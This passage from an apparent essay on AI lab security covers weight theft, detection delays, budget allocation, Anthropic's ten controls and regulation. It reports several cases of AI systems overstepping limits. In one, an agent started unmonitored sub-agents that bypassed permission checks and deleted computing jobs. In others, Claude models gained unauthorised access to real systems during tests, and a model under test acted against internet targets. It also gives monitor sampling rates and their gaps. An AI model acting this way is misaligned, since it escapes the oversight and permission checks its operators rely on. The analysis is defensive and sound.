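The same problem affects what people know about attackers' methods. During the SolarWinds investigation, CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* warned that the hackers probably had other, undiscovered ways in. Smith told the Senate that only the attacker knew everything that had happened.

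The public record also leaves out spies who were caught in secret, which makes states look harder to detect than they are. The Dutch government said that it rarely makes its intelligence services' findings public and had done so deliberately in this case. Other services must also have caught spies and kept quiet, perhaps to go on watching them. It is difficult to guess which of the two gaps in the record is larger, but a lab can't rely on secret catches, because they may never lead to a warning.

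*Make 0day Hard*, a presentation by Project Zero, the Google team that searches for zero-days, warns that public knowledge of attack methods may differ from what attackers know in private. Attackers have reason to withhold information and mislead, so "the data you see is not the data you need". Defenders still have to model attackers' behaviour, but the presentation cautions that people stop questioning a model once it supports policies that suit the business.

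An AI lab could adopt either view of hardening because it is convenient. If the lab doesn't want to slow its researchers down with isolated networks, it may want to believe that a state on a harder path gets caught. If it wants to spend less on security, it can tell itself that a state will get in whatever the lab does. The public cases are too few and too skewed to rule out either belief, so the lab needs its own evidence. For instance, it can hire a team to imitate a patient spy and measure how long its staff take to notice.

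### Before and after the weights leave

Discovering an intrusion can stop the thief from getting a complete set of weights only if the discovery comes before the copying ends. Mandiant's figures include discoveries made both before and after that point.

Late discovery may be more common than discovery during the copying. Suppose the fast thief in the example finishes copying in 20 days, then stays another 200 to wait for the next model. With d at 0.5%, the lab has a 10% chance of noticing during the copying and a 57% chance of noticing only afterwards.

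A lab that discovers a theft late can still shut the intruder out before the next model is ready and warn the people whom the stolen model might endanger. Intruders of this kind come back. Mandia said investigators recognise the SolarWinds group partly because it goes after the same people and the same sorts of documents each time it returns.

To learn what happened, however, the lab needs old logs. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, which Mandiant considers too short because some intruders stay for more than a year. If an intruder took 200 days to copy the weights, a lab with 90 days of logs would have lost the record of the first 110 by the end. It might not be able to tell how the intruder got in or whether the weights had been stolen, and would have to assume they had.

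When an intrusion is discovered late, much of the benefit goes to organisations other than the victim. When FireEye (2020) announced the SolarWinds campaign, it released signatures that any organisation could use to look for the same intruders. It also worked with Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy to trigger a switch that stopped the malicious code from running. This took away a tool that had reached thousands of organisations, though it didn't remove the hackers from networks they had already entered. FireEye couldn't undo the theft of the tools it uses to test customers' security, and the best it could do was publish more than 500 countermeasures against them. By February 2021 it had seen no sign that anyone had used the stolen tools.

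The same thing happened in The Hague. The MIVD's director said the service hadn't known about the technique the GRU officers planned to use. Once it had their equipment, it could learn how the technique worked, and so could the allies it told. This didn't protect the sports officials in Rio and Lausanne, whose passwords the GRU had already stolen.

If a lab forces a state to use a secret exploit and then discovers it, other targets may benefit more than the lab does. Suppose the state would have used the same exploit on ten more organisations, costing each $20m. By exposing it, the lab could save them up to $200m, but its own weights would already have been stolen. The saving is smaller if AI lets the state replace the exploit within a month, because the state can then attack most of the ten anyway. There is no saving if nobody notices the exploit being used.

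Exposure also narrows the gap that worries Project Zero, because every software maker can then study and design against a method that only one intelligence service knew. The presentation argues that openness helps defenders more than attackers, and that fixing whole classes of flaws works best alongside fixing individual ones. A single discovery could therefore do lasting damage to a state's reserve, even if the state can easily replace the exploit it lost.

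A lab has weak reasons to provide this public service. Mandia told Congress that companies hesitate to share what they know about a break-in because they fear lawsuits, a falling share price and bad publicity. An AI lab that admitted to losing its weights would face all of these, and would also tell its rivals that a copy was in circulation. Mandia proposed a confidential reporting system with legal protection for companies that come forward, modelled on the one American pilots and air traffic controllers use to report safety problems. Smith went further and asked the senators to make notification compulsory, even though the duty would apply to Microsoft too.

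## How to divide an AI lab's security budget

A lab has to decide what security to buy before it knows who will attack or how. The budget has to cover engineers' and researchers' time as well as money, because their time is often scarcer. How attackers respond when a path closes gives some guidance on what to buy first and when to stop.

### Closing the cheap paths together

Suppose a lab has ten cheap attack paths, and each criminal group tries three at random. A group gets in if at least one of its three is open.

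| Paths still open | Groups that get in |
|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 0 | 0% |

Closing the first five of the ten cheap paths keeps out only 8% of groups, while closing the last one keeps out 30%. A lab that stops halfway and moves its engineers to another project therefore gains little protection. Closing nine paths keeps out none of the groups if they use AI agents that can try all ten.

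The lab also needs a complete list of its attack paths, and Anthropic's has been incomplete. Months after contractors used a data-labelling platform to reach Mythos Preview, the company acknowledged that its February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", as The Next Web reports. The lab should therefore spend some of its first money on people who look for unlisted paths.

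A path can also stay open after the lab learns about it. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could boost China’s AI race* describes a flaw that could let outsiders read the full hidden reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Access to that reasoning makes distillation more effective. Researchers reported the flaw in May 2026, and according to Transformer the companies had done nothing about it by mid-August.

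### Shared checkpoints before single paths

Suppose a thief can try five separate paths, each of which works 37% of the time. The chance that at least one works is about 90%. To halve that by hardening the paths, the lab has to cut each path's success rate to about 11%. One checkpoint shared by all five paths gives the same result if it stops half of all thieves.

The drawback is that one mistake can disable a checkpoint for every path at once. Anthropic made this kind of mistake when it tested its models' hacking skills, and admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. Spending on a second checkpoint of a different kind is often better than spending on a more elaborate version of the first. If each fails 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both fail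 at once only 1% of the time.

Checkpoints can also distract from duller work. Holden Karnofsky led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy and defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks the limit on outgoing data was a reasonable use of effort, but worries that the focus on such measures led the company to neglect "unsexy" security work, the many small improvements across the board. He also thinks that even without the limit, Anthropic could probably have met its goal of stopping everyone except states and sophisticated insiders.

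If he is right, the limit is most useful against the attackers Anthropic doesn't promise to stop. A lab worried mainly about criminals should then finish the small improvements first. A lab worried about states shouldn't wait that long, because a state will probably find some way in, and the checkpoint may be the only control it can't avoid.

### Detection in time to stop the copying

If copying the weights takes 20 days, an alarm that detects 80% of thefts but only after 30 days stops none of them, while one that detects 30% within an hour could stop nearly all of the thefts it detects. The lab also needs someone on duty who is allowed to cut the connection without consulting anyone first.

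*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an accident that was detected late. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were not monitored. Anthropic found out when one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs, a visible loss that a thief copying files would not cause.

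Anthropic's monitoring is uneven even among the agents it covers. One monitor reviews 25% of the most consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other agent traffic. If a piece of misuse takes ten steps and each step is sampled independently, the chance of sampling at least one step is 94% in the first case and 2% in the second. Both reviews happen after the event, so even if every action were reviewed, the company would learn only what had already gone wrong.

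Anthropic has since built a classifier that is closer to what a lab should buy. When a model tries to break out of a test environment, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It monitors AI models and wouldn't detect a human thief, but a lab can protect the storage that holds its weights in the same way, by blocking unusual transfers first and having someone investigate afterwards.

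### Slow items

Some defences take years to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise labs that may eventually need protection against states to start planning now for secure buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from before the current generation of models, puts the research needed for SL5 at perhaps five years. When Karnofsky wrote in February 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, the capabilities that call for such protection. On those figures, a lab that starts today will not have the protection ready in time for the first models that need it.

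Planning is much cheaper than building, though. Suppose a lab could open a secure data centre two years sooner by spending $10m now on site designs and vetting procedures, and it sees a 30% chance of ever needing one. The planning is worth paying for if two years of earlier protection would be worth more than about $33m if the lab did need one.

Defences that take a long time to build need the same staff as the work of closing cheap attack paths. In May 2026 Anthropic moved resources from its long-term projects, which included work on isolated networks, to its broad list of improvements, because it expected the list to improve safety more. That was sensible while cheap paths were open. But there will always be urgent small jobs, so a lab that makes the same choice every year will never build the slower defences. A small permanent team that nobody can reassign would help.

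The best time to pay for a building's security is before the building exists, which matters for Anthropic because it is starting to build its own data centres.

### When to stop

Suppose the three cheapest paths into a lab cost an attacker $20m, $30m and $60m, and every $1m the lab spends on securing a path adds $5m to the attacker's cost. If the lab spends its whole $6m budget on the first path, that path will cost $50m, but the attacker will switch to the second, which still costs $30m. If the lab instead spends $4m on the first path and $2m on the second, both will cost $40m, so the cheapest attack will cost $10m more than if the lab had secured only the first path.

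A real lab doesn't know how hard each attack path is, but any teams it hires to break in can record how much time and help each path took. When the path it has been securing is no longer the easiest, the lab should move its money to the one that now is. It should repeat this comparison for each kind of attacker.

### Anthropic's ten controls

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* explains the purpose of each of the ten controls on its model weights, and the August edition lists the same controls again. Anthropic doesn't say which controls are specific to one attack path, so the last column is an inference from its descriptions.

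| Control | Purpose | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the rate of outgoing data | Make copying slower and easier to notice | Shared checkpoint |
| Approval by a second employee | Stop one person or account from opening the weights alone | Shared checkpoint |
| Limits on cloud storage | Keep weights out of storage that the company doesn't control | Shared checkpoint |
| Separated networks | Stop intruders from moving to more sensitive systems | Shared checkpoint |
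| Central monitoring | Notice suspicious patterns anywhere | Shared checkpoint |
| Approved software only | Block malware on employees' devices | Path-specific |
| Hardware security keys | Defeat fake login pages | Path-specific |
| Approved devices only | Reject logins from other computers | Path-specific |
| Hourly re-authentication | Shorten the use of stolen cloud logins | Path-specific |
| Approved network locations only | Make stolen logins useless from elsewhere | Path-specific |

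Four of the five path-specific controls deal with stolen logins. They back each other up, but adding another would probably help less than spending the same money elsewhere. These controls do little against an employee whom a state has recruited, because that person already has a real key, an approved laptop and a desk on the right network.

Even the shared checkpoints don't cover every path. A limit on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of a data centre. Requiring a second employee's approval does little if an exploit lets an attacker control the approval system, or if the second employee approves requests without reading them.

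None of the ten measures covers staff vetting or guards at data centres. The February report names physical attacks as one of six kinds the company plans for, so Anthropic may have such measures and not list them. If it doesn't, they should be a high priority for new spending, since the approval rule and the limit on outgoing data would otherwise have to stop a recruited employee on their own.

### The 2026 hardening drive

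In early April 2026 Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to harden the company's defences. The effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The company thought its exposure was growing faster than its defences because Mythos was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers, employees were using far more autonomous agents, and the company was adding infrastructure quickly.

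Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to help, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Such criteria are a good way to close cheap attack paths as a group, because a team can't leave while the last few are still open.

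Two of the resulting measures affect many attack paths. Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so a program that needs an outside connection now requires an exception. The company also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. If a lab cuts such access from 200 people to 20, a foreign recruiter has a tenth as many useful targets, and the lab can vet each person more thoroughly.

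Anthropic hasn't said what the drive cost. If each of the 150 engineers cost $500,000 a year and stayed for three months, the total for their time was about $19m. The delayed features may well have cost more.

Anthropic says the drive overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other organisations. On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models got unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and an outside test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Nobody was trying to steal weights, and Anthropic says its internal security didn't contribute to the incidents. But like the data-labelling suppliers in April, the evaluators had access to powerful models, and Anthropic had paid less attention to their systems than to its own. It now asks evaluators to keep tests off the internet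 by default and to check the isolation before each one.

OpenAI also accepted delays for security. In August it slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Transformer adds that OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused some internal use. Dean Ball, a recent OpenAI hire, said some of these decisions slowed internal development but were right. Restricting a strong model before its release makes sense because a stolen copy is worth most then.

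### Whether to aim at states

Existing rules don't settle how much a lab should spend defending against attackers it may be unable to stop. People who took Anthropic's earlier safety policy at its word thought it required the company to protect models with certain dangerous capabilities against state-backed programmes or pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that implied promise with recommendations for the whole industry.

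Karnofsky gives several reasons for the change. He saw no plausible way to achieve such protection in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or by restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. He didn't think a pause by Anthropic alone would help, because some companies close behind would see it as an opportunity. He also thought the policy was distorting the company's judgement. Admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have been extremely damaging, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, however.

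GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reports the policy's related argument that if Anthropic fell behind, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

Karnofsky works for the company that benefits from the change, but the pressure he describes is believable because it reflects badly on his employer. RAND's 2024 report calls SL5 "currently not possible", which supports his view of what is feasible. The claim that a pause would only help worse companies is much harder to check, and any company in a race can make it.

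His argument is also limited to opposing a promise to pause. He does not oppose spending on defences against states, and he wants labs to reduce risk as much as they can for a given amount of harm to the business. Anne Neuberger's view that someone should require the labs to do more is compatible with most of this. A lab that is years away from SL5 may still be able to improve its security substantially by next summer.

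The disagreement is sharper over whether SL4 would be enough. Brass, a RAND researcher, expects the most capable states to be able to steal from a lab at SL4 if they make it a top priority. Any plan that depends on only a few companies having the best models therefore needs stronger security than SL4.

One definition of SL5 is security that gives an 80–90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years. A sceptic with experience of high-security systems replies that no known measures would protect a file in regular use that well, and that labs would refuse the necessary isolation anyway.

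A lab that met this definition would still face a 5–11% chance of theft each year, assuming a constant rate. For a model that leads the field for only six months, the chance of theft in that time is about 3–5%. But if three labs with similar models all met the definition, the chance that at least one would lose its weights within two years would be 27–49%, assuming the attempts succeed or fail independently.

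These numbers are a reason to concentrate the strongest protection on a few models. A lab has to run a popular product on many machines that serve the public, but it can keep an internal model on a few isolated ones. It should also set aside some money to limit the harm after a theft, for example by helping to fix software that the stolen model could attack. That spending is useful however the thief got in. The sceptic prefers it to prevention but doubts that labs will spend this way, because they would have to admit that their defences will probably fail.

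### The cost in research speed

The main drawback of isolation is that it slows research. Suppose a lab is six months ahead of its nearest rival, a theft would wipe out that lead, and isolation would cut the chance of theft over the next year from 50% to 20%. Isolation would then save an expected 1.8 months of lead. That gain outweighs a 10% slowdown in research, which would lose the lab 1.2 months over the year, but not a 20% slowdown, which would lose it 2.4 months.

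Anthropic's prototypes of isolated workflows are therefore worth funding even if the company never adopts the full design, because they measure how much isolation slows work, and the decision depends on that. Without a measurement, researchers can overstate the slowdown and security staff can understate it.

Organisations without products to sell also face pressure to move quickly. A model that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing acted against real targets on the internet. According to Transformer, the institute said it hadn't built the internet controls it should have, because models were improving so fast that it had to prioritise harder evaluations.

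The calculation leaves out harm to outsiders, so a lab could have sound commercial reasons to refuse isolation that would benefit the public.

### Who should pay

A lab should pay for defences against attackers who would mainly hurt the lab itself. A leading lab doesn't need public money for security keys or data-centre guards.

The case for government help is stronger for services that companies can't buy. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the highest levels of protection for research ideas may require government involvement, and the measures they list include vetting staff to government standards. A lab also can't run its own counter-intelligence service. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* recommends a partnership that combines government resources with the companies' AI expertise, partly because companies have little incentive to invest so much themselves. It also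 warns that government involvement has its own risks.

Public money could replace what a lab would have spent anyway. A government could avoid some of this by paying only for work above a compulsory minimum.

Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, tested such a minimum in a simulation of 5,000 companies and 50 ransomware gangs. In each round, every company bought security, bought insurance or did neither, whichever gave it the lowest expected loss. Each gang picked 100 companies and attacked those it expected to profit from and could afford to attack.

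With no minimum, the companies lost all their money in each of 100 runs. Most chose to buy nothing, which looked best for each company on its own. The gangs robbed the weakest companies first and used the ransoms to pay for attacks on the stronger ones.

Requiring companies to spend 1% of their resources on security each round didn't save them, though they now spent most of their money on security instead of ransoms. With a 2% minimum, the average chance of stopping an attack passed 70% within about ten rounds, while the gangs were still poor. The gangs could no longer afford to attack, and the companies spent less on security in total than they had under the 1% rule. Higher minimums also stopped the attacks but wasted money. Compulsory insurance made almost no difference.

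The result depends heavily on the set-up. Wealth never grows in the main simulation. When Hastings and Sethumadhavan let it grow by 1% or more a round, the companies outgrew their losses even with no security. They also don't model how a break-in at one company can lead to a break-in at another, and they don't claim that the simulation closely matches reality.

The 2% figure therefore doesn't carry over to AI labs. A state doesn't need to rob a weak lab to pay for an attack on a strong one, so no level of security spending will cut off its funding. Frontier labs are also few, so they could agree on a standard much more easily than 5,000 companies could.

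But there is a different reason to set a minimum for labs. If three labs have similar models and only two improve their security, a state can steal from the third. The other two labs' spending then does little to keep such a model out of the state's hands. Each lab therefore has less reason to spend unless it knows the others will too, and a compulsory minimum would give it that assurance.

The minimum should specify results instead of spending. 2% of Anthropic's recent quarterly bill for computing and infrastructure would be about $200m, and a lab could spend that much on a fifth layer of protection against stolen logins. A regulator could instead ask outside testers to start with an ordinary employee's access and try to copy a dummy file as large as the real weights. The lab would pass if it stopped the copying in time.

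When Karnofsky wrote in February, he thought no regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires disclosure, which doesn't close any attack paths. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed going further by requiring developers of the most capable models to test them for a defined set of catastrophic risks, show how they had reduced those risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the authority to act.

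Anthropic also plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. These evaluators could help with security because they could read the unpublished caveats on Anthropic's controls. The company has an interest in how it is supervised, so a government should decide what the evaluators may inspect.

Karnofsky also observes that lawmakers find it much easier to require what AI developers already do than what none of them does. If a lab shows that it can run its best model in isolation without losing much speed, lawmakers could therefore find it easier to require the same of its rivals. But this also gives labs a reason not to adopt burdensome protections voluntarily, since those protections may become compulsory for all of them.
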